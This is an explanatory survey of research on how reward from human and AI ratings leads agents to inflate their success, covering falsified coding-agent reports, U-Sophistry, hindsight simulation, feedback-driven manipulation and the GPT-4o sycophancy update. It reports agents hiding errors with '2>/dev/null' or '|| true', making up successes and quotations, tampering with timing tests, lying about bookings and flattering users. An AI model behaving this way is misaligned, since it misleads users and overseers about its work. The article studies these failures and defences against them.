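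The skipping agent also shows a weakness in the definition of overjustification, which is broader than the everyday idea of an agent that spends too much effort on proving its worth. Skipping is clearly deceptive inflation, but it also meets the definition of overjustification, and Lang and colleagues mark it as both in their results. Evaluators had underestimated the quiet successes, and when the agent stops installing anything, there are no successes left to underestimate, though the evaluators are no better informed.

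Emmons illustrates both failures with examples from his childhood, when his parents asked him to clean the house. He could sweep dirt under the sofa, which is deceptive inflation. Or he could detour through the living room with his broom so that his parents would see him working, which would waste time and block their view of the television.

Making evaluators more suspicious can only partly solve the problem, because it can lead to overjustification. According to Emmons, the team considered having evaluators choose their beliefs strategically to get a better-behaved agent. In the earlier example, evaluators who treated every empty log as if p were 0.6 would train the agent to log normally. But suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the agent should skip it. Skipping is worth 0, but these evaluators value it at −1.2 because it looks like a hidden failure. They correctly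 value an open attempt at −0.4. The agent will therefore attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

Overjustification may not always be bad. Filan suggests that he would quite like an AI to put effort into keeping him informed, and Emmons agrees that overjustification is more of a trade-off than a new danger. If a longer log helps developers notice problems and build a safer agent, that benefit should count towards the true return, and verbose logging might then be the best policy.

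### Testing the thresholds, and the assumptions behind them

Lang and colleagues checked their thresholds in a simulation. A program replaced the evaluator and supplied the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible attempts. Ordinary reward-fitting software learned a reward from these probabilities, and a standard algorithm then found the best policy for that reward. The researchers repeated this for many combinations of belief and penalty.

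In the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the algebra predicted. In the NumPy example, the predictions failed in four settings, where the agent chose verbose logging instead of skipping the installation. The simulation shows that ordinary reward fitting learns apparent returns in a very small world. The researchers chose the numbers that represented the evaluator's beliefs, so the simulation is not evidence about people.

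The theorem also assumes that observations are deterministic, so the same events always produce the same log. Real logs vary a little, but it is probably a more serious simplification to assume that evaluators consider every possible course of events and calculate an average. Nobody reads a log of several thousand lines this way, and Lang and colleagues suggest that future models should instead describe people's beliefs about a few important features.

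The Bradley-Terry rule is also unrealistic, but in a way that strengthens the result. Under this rule, if people choose one log over another 80% of the time, the software can work out exactly how much more they value it. Real choices are less informative. Filan calls the assumption generous because training in the model extracts everything that people's choices could reveal and still goes wrong. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which no pattern of choices would lead to the best policy, because two outcomes of different value look identical. Software that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account can sometimes do better, although some ambiguity may remain. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach.

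Finally, the theorem is about policies that are optimal for the learned reward, and real training may stop well before reaching one. An agent that never tries hiding its errors can't learn that hiding them increases its reward. But programmers use `2>/dev/null` in plenty of ordinary scripts, so a language model trained on those scripts has already learned to hide errors this way.

### Reports of work that nobody did

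Coding agents now often finish a job by writing a report, and many developers read the report without checking what the agent did. An agent that writes its own report can claim successes that never happened as well as hide its failures. Lang and colleagues leave this situation out of their model, in which the log depends only on what happens on the computer, but they do mention that an AI managing your savings could falsely assure you that they are growing.

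In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. In one conversation, a developer asked an agent to fix an error about missing database tables. The agent added code and said that the tables would now exist before any other program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent only then discovered that its code was throwing away every database instruction because each one began with a comment.

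Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that users challenged and agents then retracted. About 69% overstated the agent's success. This fits deceptive inflation, but the sampling also favours that result, since users have little reason to challenge an agent for understating its success. The sample also omits every false claim that users believed, and those matter most for training.

Controlled tests avoid this problem because the researchers know what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Agents in these runs were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted in the files.

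Agents also misreport their work when they meet an obstacle. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks they could not complete as instructed. The agents often guessed a result or switched to another source of information without saying so, then answered as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent might, for example, report a successful download and hand over a file it had made up.

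*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the actual state of the software they were using. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, agents claimed success in 75.8% of failures. This figure covers only agents designed to announce when they have finished, and that design may explain some of the false claims. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after only a brief look around. That looks more like carelessness than an elaborate attempt to conceal failure.

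It is usually hard to tell whether a false report is a lie or a mistake. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, which draws on observations of 16 models working as agents, notes that models rarely state an intention to lie in their written reasoning. False statements that happen to serve the agent's interests are more common. The agent with the faulty database code may have misunderstood what it had written. Lang and colleagues' definition depends on whether training encouraged the behaviour, not on whether the agent meant to deceive.

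### Did human ratings cause it?

None of these studies shows that a reward caused the false reports. They examine finished models, which developers usually train on a mixture of human judgements, AI judgements and automatic tests. Agents may also make false claims by mistake, or because they imitate the confident way people write about finished work. The false grasp of 2017 is better evidence for the mechanism in this respect, because the reward in that case came from human judgements.

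Cases involving automatic tests are not evidence for Lang and colleagues' model, which depends on what the evaluator believes happened. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found OpenAI's o3 manipulating METR's tests in about 1–2% of cases. In one timed test, o3 replaced Python's timing functions with its own code, which returned artificially short times. This shows that an AI model can exploit a badly protected measurement, but the trick did not require anyone to believe anything false.

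AI judges are an intermediate case, because they form something like a belief from the text they receive. Yang and colleagues describe an example from earlier work in which Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the output of software tools, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. The judge gave it higher scores, although its predictions were no more accurate. As in deceptive inflation, the apparent return rose without the true return, but the judge was a program, and it is unclear whether the assurances would have misled human evaluators. Persuasive text doesn't always mislead AI judges. Yang and colleagues also cite tests in which persuasive answers with no relevant content won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

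*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training affects honesty. The researchers took an early and a later version of a model from reinforcement learning and gave copies of each opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The later version broke the promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and the gap between its two rates was much larger than the early version's 16 points. A test of falsifying logs showed a similar pattern.

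This is roughly what one would expect if reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever the grader rewards. It doesn't show that human graders taught the model to lie, and the later version was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Developers have begun to look for signs of this kind of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how its work will be graded. OpenAI also cautions that the absence of observed failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

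A better test would train two copies of the same agent on human ratings. One copy's evaluators would see only its reports, while the other's would also see the full record of its work. If Lang and colleagues' account is right, the agent judged from reports alone should make more false claims of success. Comparing the agents before and after training would also show whether the ratings caused these false claims or just failed to remove them.

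### Checking the report against the record

The easiest remedy is to put more information in the log. When a command finishes, the computer returns an exit status, a number that shows whether it succeeded. Adding `2>/dev/null` does not change this number, so an evaluator who saw the exit status would know that the CUDA installation had failed. The agent might then learn to disguise the exit status as well, for example by adding `|| true`, which makes a failed command count as a success. Showing the commands along with their output would expose both tricks, but the evaluator would have more to read.

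Yang and colleagues automated some of this reading with a detector, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It scored 93% on 419 real reports (macro-F1, which weights performance on faithful and unfaithful reports equally). The same model scored about 13 percentage points lower when the researchers gave it the records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The records therefore already contain the information needed to catch most false reports, but Yang and colleagues could not settle 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected because the records did not show what had happened.

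A checker that can read the agent's log can still be misled, either by the agent's final report or by the log itself. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, AI judges took a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. On AppWorld, they also took long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read information and changed nothing.

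Li and colleagues build the checking into training. A monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and reports any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks the monitor's report against the record. The monitor gains points for exposing real deception and loses points for false accusations or missed deception, while the agent receives a penalty whenever the verifier confirms an accusation. The verifier can make errors, as long as they are small enough that an accurate report still earns the monitor a higher score than an inaccurate one.

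The tests used small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On a simulated shopping task, the method improved the rate of success without deception by 39.8% over the strongest alternative, and it still helped when the monitor was less capable than the agent. The tests involved no human ratings, so it is unclear how well the method would work against tricks that fool people.

The penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from hiding errors. In the installation example at p = 0.2, hiding errors looks 0.3 better than normal logging, and half of the attempts produce a hidden failure. If the monitor catches every hidden failure, a penalty of more than 0.6 for each one makes normal logging the better choice for the agent. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to be more than 1.2.

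## Readers with three minutes to check an answer

People can miss an error even when the screen shows everything they need to find it. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, people had three minutes to judge each of a language model's answers to questions about a long text, with the text in front of them. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 3,700 words. Reading that much takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, so the evaluators had time to read about a fifth of an average text.

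The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF makes a model more convincing to people with three minutes to check an answer without making it more accurate. They call this effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". Earlier studies had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people. Other researchers have since questioned whether the effect in this study was unintended.

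### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had decided which answer was correct. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding exercises. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

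The researchers used two small open models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters. After learning to imitate example answers, the models went through reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments for answers. The people who gave these verdicts had no time limit.
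- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two chatbots and choose the better one.
- For programming, a fixed rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The programming task used a rule instead of a reward model because there were too few human verdicts to train one. The rule imitates how people checked programs in a pilot study, where they ran an average of 2.4 simple tests on each. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests.

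None of these rewards came from people with a fixed time limit, although visitors to Chatbot Arena may well have hurried. The timed evaluators only judged the models' outputs before and after reinforcement learning, so the study can show whether tricks learned from a flawed reward also work on hurried people, but not whether a model would learn those tricks from hurried people's ratings.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork and kept 35 after a trial round, dropping those who did badly, particularly those who just agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 evaluators, mostly computer science or electronic engineering students. These evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether the outputs were produced before or after RLHF. The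 researchers paid more for correct verdicts (\$3 instead of \$1.50 in the reading task), so the evaluators had less reason to rush than people paid a flat rate per item.

### More approval for wrong answers

After RLHF, evaluators accepted more outputs, although correctness barely increased.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
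| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate counts both wrong outputs that evaluators accepted and correct outputs that they rejected, while the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted. The researchers calculated the false positive rate using only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so that they compared the two versions on the same questions.

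If we assume that the share of correct outputs stayed the same, we can use the first two columns of figures to estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs and how much to correct ones. Accepting one more wrong output raises both approval and error, while accepting one more correct output raises approval and lowers error. The extra approval of wrong outputs is therefore half the sum of the increases in approval and error, and the extra approval of correct outputs is half the difference. By this estimate, evaluators accepted about 14 points more wrong programs and practically no more correct ones. With the task-specific reward model, they accepted 10.8 points more wrong answers but 4.8 points fewer correct ones.

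The error rate also indicates how much a model would gain by being right if these evaluators supplied its reward. If half of the answers are correct, as is roughly true in the reading task, an error rate of $e$ means that evaluators accept correct answers more often than wrong ones by a margin of $1 - 2e$. With the general reward model, this margin fell from 18 points to 4. With the task-specific one, it fell from 14 points to minus 17, so the evaluators would have rewarded wrong answers more often than correct ones. These are rough estimates from 250 questions, but further training on such verdicts would provide little reward for becoming more accurate.

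The figures contain some noise. The same initial reading model has a false positive rate of 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other, partly because the comparisons use different questions. The increases of 18 to 24 points are much larger than this difference. They were also widespread, with 71% to 90% of evaluators making more errors after RLHF, depending on the setup. The evidence is weakest for programming, where a test across only ten evaluators gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

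The evaluators tried at least as hard when checking output from after RLHF. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs from after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 seconds for those from before) and wrote slightly more tests.

The three-minute limit probably caused some of the errors, because untimed readers had found the correct answers in the same texts. But those readers had not first read a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. The study had no group that judged the model's arguments without a time limit, so it can't show how many errors extra time would have prevented.

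### How the wrong answers got through

In the reading task, RLHF mostly made the model better at inventing evidence. The model already did this before RLHF, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. Asked about redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, both versions wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money. Before RLHF, the model argued vaguely that publishers could save on some things and invest in others. Afterwards, it made up quotations with precise figures, including a gain of \$16 billion a year for the US economy. An evaluator accepted that answer because of the statistics, although a gain for the whole economy is hardly evidence about publishers' income.

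The later version's arguments were also more consistent. The earlier version's arguments sometimes started in support of one answer and ended in support of the other, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, the errors were more often a single false step in otherwise sensible reasoning, or a real quotation from the text that did not support the conclusion.

A computer can catch invented quotations almost instantly by searching the text for them. Khan and colleagues used such a tool in earlier experiments on debates between AI models, marking each quotation as verified or unverified. With this tool, evaluators would not have to spend their three minutes looking for sentences that don't exist. It would not catch bad reasoning or real quotations used misleadingly, so a person would still have to check for those.

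In the programming task, incorrect programs written after RLHF could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while incorrect programs written before RLHF typically failed the first one. In one example, the program written after RLHF looked better to the evaluator, even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier program passed 58.3%. We would expect this from a model rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. The model had no access to the evaluators' tests, but they were similar enough to the tests in its reward that the same programs passed both.

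The later programs were also harder to read. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that do one job each) and more complicated branching, so evaluators often gave up following the logic and relied on tests. The programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Except for the counts of helper functions and branches, these descriptions come from selected examples and evaluators' comments, so they don't show how often each tactic worked.

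Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs without human readers, using a probe. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. Earlier researchers had tested one on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger, and reported a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. On the model from the programming task, the probe did little better than chance. A model trained this way has to register the trigger, which a probe can detect, but there may be no comparable signal in a model that simply writes a bad program.

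### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna and colleagues, who had planned to build on the original experiments, published a re-examination of the study in December 2025 and a version for the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, they got a similar result, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But they noticed that the trained model had learned to give the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

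This led Chandna and colleagues to check the text the model had received. The training software had cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o, asked to compare the full and shortened stories, judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to settle the question. A reader who got all the answerable questions right and guessed on the others would score only 56 or 57%. Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens at once, so the stories needed some shortening, but far less than this.

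The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so making its arguments more convincing was almost the only way for the policy to gain reward. Chandna and colleagues therefore think the experiment resembles the earlier ones that set out to produce misleading models. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that training on users' ratings has produced misleading behaviour in practice.

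They also complain that the paper never mentions these restrictions. This is slightly unfair about the reward model, because the paper's appendix lists the inputs for each stage of training, and the passage isn't among them. But the paper doesn't explain this omission or mention that the policy got shortened stories, and most readers would assume that a model answering questions about a text had received the text.

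### What happened when the models got the full text

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had originally fallen from about 52% to about 50%. They report the rise as 36% to 70% in an appendix, so the starting figure is less certain than the final one. In both versions, reward and accuracy rose together, and the reward hacking disappeared.

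This is good evidence that the original setup prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but weaker evidence about why people were misled. The team reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody measured how often people accepted the new model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue very persuasively for its wrong answers.

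The rerun changed the model and the prompts as well as the amount of text. It used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, because Llama 3.1 can read much longer inputs, and the new prompts asked for reasoning before the answer instead of after it. The prompts also told the policy and the reward model that a checker would mark quotations as verified or unverified, which alone could make invented quotations less rewarding.

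To separate these changes, the team ran another test with the new model and prompts but the original restrictions, which gave the reward model no story and the policy a heavily shortened one. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so comparing this run with the one that used full stories shows that the missing text held accuracy down. But the reward hacking was absent in this run too, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. This contradicts the team's claim that the reward hacking in the original was "entirely due to" the missing information.

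The result also depends on what counts as reward hacking. In this test, Chandna and colleagues define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. A model whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays at 50% would not meet this definition, but it would fit the original finding that approval rose and correctness hardly changed. Finding out whether the effect had disappeared would require people to judge the arguments.

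A control in the original paper helps a little. Wen and colleagues trained further models directly on correctness and had people judge their outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. If the runs on the reading task used the same shortened stories, missing text in the policy's input was not enough to make a model misleading. However, the reward for correctness ignored the arguments, so it didn't train the model to make them convincing. The control therefore can't show how a reward model given the story would have scored them.

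The criticism affects the programming result less. The software cut off about 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues point out that the length limit may have encouraged dense code that is harder to read. They would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the programming experiment. The main reservation about that result is that its reward came from a rule imitating people rather than from human feedback.

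### Was the missing information part of the design?

The original researchers replied that they limited the information on purpose. Real evaluators don't have time to check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article stands in for a person who hasn't read it. They added that they never instructed or directly rewarded the model to deceive anyone, and that a flawed reward doesn't make the resulting deception intentional. They defended shortening the stories by arguing that such cuts are common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

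The defence of the reward model is partly reasonable, because a hurried evaluator and a reward model without the text will both tend to favour arguments that merely sound right. But the evaluators in the study could look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do. The first author also told Chandna and colleagues that the judges in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments had not read the whole story either. But those judges had other help, such as the quotation checker and, in some versions, an opponent arguing for the other answer.

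The reply works less well for the policy, because evaluators' lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer the question. A company might hide it by accident or to save money, and it is useful to know that this could make the model more misleading. But the problem would be with the training data, and giving evaluators more time would not fix it.

### Varying time and access separately

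To find the cause, researchers would have to vary three things independently: whether the policy gets the full story, whether the reward model gets it, and whether the people whose verdicts train the reward model have three minutes or unlimited time. Each of the eight combinations needs several training runs, all with the same base model, prompts and number of verdicts.

New evaluators would then judge the finished models' answers, with the full story on the screen. Half would have three minutes and half would have no time limit. The most important result would be the false positive rate on questions that all the models get wrong, measured before and after training.

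If the evaluators' time limit causes the problem, models trained on three-minute verdicts should mislead people more than models trained on untimed ones, even when the policy and the reward model both have the full story. This is plausible because a reward model with the full story can still learn people's mistakes, just as one with exact hand positions can learn to prefer a false grasp. If missing text is the cause, the false positive rate should rise when either model lacks the story and change little with the time limit. Both could also matter, for example if training on three-minute verdicts does harm only when the policy can't find the right answer.

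Removing the time limit for the final judges would show whether extra time solves the problem. If they reject answers that three-minute judges accept, the three-minute judges didn't have enough time to find the errors. If they accept the same answers, the arguments are persuasive enough to survive a careful reading, and a longer limit won't help much.

The full experiment would be expensive for a university group. Chandna and colleagues needed about three days on eight A100 graphics processors for each run with full stories, so three runs for each of the eight combinations would take up to 72 days on the same equipment. Collecting 8,525 three-minute verdicts would also take 426 hours of evaluators' time, compared with 150 hours for the entire original human study. A smaller version could give both models the full story and vary only the time limit for the training verdicts. It would need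 six runs, or about 18 days, and would directly test the claim about hurried evaluators.

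## Ratings given before the outcome is known

Someone who rates a chatbot's shopping advice at the end of the conversation doesn't yet know whether the advice was good, because the product hasn't arrived. The rating depends on what they expect to happen, and much of that expectation comes from the chatbot. No improvement to the display could show them the outcome, because it doesn't exist yet. By contrast, removing errors from a log raises the apparent return by hiding something that has already happened.

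The numbers in this illustration are invented. A shopper needs a television with a certain feature, and there is a 40% chance that the one on offer has it. A satisfied buyer counts as +1 and a disappointed one as −1. The chatbot doesn't know whether the television has the feature. It can honestly reply "I cannot confirm that", and the shopper then buys nothing, which counts as 0. Or it can falsely claim to be certain that the television has the feature, which leaves the shopper 90% sure of it.

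| Reply | Value when rated at once | Value when rated after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot confirm that" | 0 | 0 |
| False assurance | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, evaluators choose the assurance over the honest reply about 69% of the time if they answer at once, but only 45% of the time if they answer after delivery. Training therefore reinforces the assurance in the first case and the honest reply in the second. If the shopper's confidence in the assurance is $b$ and the real chance that it is true is $p$, the assurance is worth $2b - 1$ at once and $2p - 1$ later. The chatbot can raise $b$ through its wording, but it can't change $p$.

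As with the side view of the robot hand, adding a few better-informed ratings wouldn't be enough. In this example, the assurance scores higher until about 79% of the ratings are given after delivery. Late ratings are also harder to collect, since people have to be contacted again and may no longer remember the conversation. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, similarly argues that single-session ratings of chatbots are easy to collect, while long-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into a training signal. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting judgements at several points in time for this reason.

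### Simulating what happens next

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be unethical to give people bad advice just to record how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate the outcomes in *RLHS* ("Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation"). After a conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model predicts what happens, and the evaluator judges the chatbot after seeing that prediction.

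They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each case, the customer has three options and a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of the options' features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the other 0.77.

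The chatbots were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the customers and the outcomes. It also supplied the judgements, including 10,000 training comparisons per task. In most experiments it judged with "partial hindsight", which leaves out some information about the options the customer didn't buy.

These are the results for Llama 2 on the shopping task, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

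| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement, although they were almost perfectly satisfied. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that a \$1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the table didn't specify this, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the \$1,438 one, which did have 8K resolution.

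Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two Llama 3 chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and had the option to return it. After this, participants gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
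| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings hardly differ, so people's immediate satisfaction gave almost no sign of which one had misled them. Rating twice can't explain the later drop, because the other group also rated twice and its average barely changed. This is unusually direct evidence of a limit of the feedback interface, since the same people changed their ratings when they learned more.

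The study is less informative about how human ratings affect training, because a language model supplied the training labels. In a separate check on ten scenarios, that model preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people every time, but this would happen about 11% of the time even if the true rate of agreement were only 80%. The purchases were also low-stakes, because the researchers assigned the requirements and paid participants \$1.10 for taking part, so participants didn't have to live with a television that was wrong for them.

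### When the simulation brings the problem back

Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot's own model can supply the outcomes used to correct it, because the simulator doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. When feedback is immediate, the evaluator averages over what the customer believes after the conversation, which the chatbot can influence. Simulated hindsight averages over the simulator's predictions instead. If developers leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, nothing the chatbot claims about a product can change the prediction for that product.

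In the television example, the simulator's estimate $q$ replaces the shopper's confidence $b$, so the assurance is worth $2q - 1$. The chatbot can no longer raise its reward by sounding more certain. But the assurance is still worth more than the honest reply whenever $q$ is above 0.5. The real chance is 0.4, so overestimating it by just over 0.1 would reinforce the wrong reply. If $q$ were 0.7, the assurance would be worth 0.4.

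Using the same model as both chatbot and simulator makes some of these errors more likely to persist. If the model has wrongly learned that all of a brand's televisions have the feature, the chatbot will recommend them and the simulator will predict satisfied customers, so training will reinforce the mistake. This is less worrying than a chatbot that learns to persuade people of whatever sells, but it disappoints customers just as much.

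A simulator can also lead to bad recommendations when its errors cancel out on average. Suppose ten televisions each have a 40% chance of having the feature, but the simulator's estimates range from 20% to 60%. A chatbot trained on these estimates can't influence the errors, but it will learn to recommend the television with the 60% estimate, which appears to be worth 0.2 and is really worth −0.2.

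The original problem returns in full if the chatbot's claims influence the simulation. For example, a developer might include the conversation in the simulator's prompt to specify what the customer asked for. The simulator may then treat the chatbot's assurance as a fact about the television, so $q$ rises with the chatbot's confidence, just as $b$ did. Updating the simulator along with the chatbot could have a similar effect if training makes both more optimistic.

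None of this did much damage in the experiment, where using the chatbot's own model lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. But shopping is easy to simulate because the product either has the required feature or doesn't. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove right or wrong, and Liang and colleagues accept that long, complicated chains of events will need a more elaborate simulation.

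They also prove that hindsight approaches an ideal judgement as the evaluator sees further ahead. If each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the reward for a step can vary by at most $\Delta$, then stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference in value between two courses of events by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 2$, this limit is about 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. But the proof assumes that the evaluator sees what really happens during those steps, so it bounds the harm from stopping too early but not the harm from a wrong simulation.

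An evaluator who knows exactly what happened to the customer may still not know that a better option existed. Liang and colleagues report that a chatbot trained with partial hindsight told a customer that only a \$950 dishwasher had the required adjustable racks, when a \$770 one had them too. The customer received a suitable dishwasher and had no reason to complain. To catch the error, the evaluator would also have to see the other options, which Liang and colleagues call "oracle hindsight".

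### Training on simulated users

Users already give companies an enormous number of immediate ratings for free by clicking thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training on such ratings could do, using language models to play the users. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained a chatbot to produce more like the good ones.

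In one test, the chatbot had to book something, such as a flight, with a software tool that returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

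A later rating would probably correct the lie, since travellers without a ticket find out at the airport. It would do less to correct the discouragement, because people who stay at home, like the dishwasher buyer, see only the outcome of their choice and never discover that the booking failed.

Another test involved users who wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Training favours this because it gains the approval of the 2% without losing that of the other 98%. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, presumably because few test questions resembled conversations with those users.

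The researchers chose how the simulated users would respond, and describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. Their results show what training can do with exploitable ratings, but not how many real people give them. They also note that chatbots usually know nothing about the paid annotators who will judge them, whereas a conversation can reveal a lot about a user. Work on learning from users has continued even so, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a way to train models directly on conversations, using each person's long-term history along with their immediate responses. That history could help a model serve people's settled preferences, but it would also make each person's weaknesses easier to find.

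### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. Fortune described a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like "god" and a "prophet", and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

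In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It gave a longer and more cautious account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data and different uses of memory and feedback, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

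OpenAI said these ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because user feedback can favour agreeable answers, OpenAI said it had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Its early assessment was that each change "may have played a part". It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

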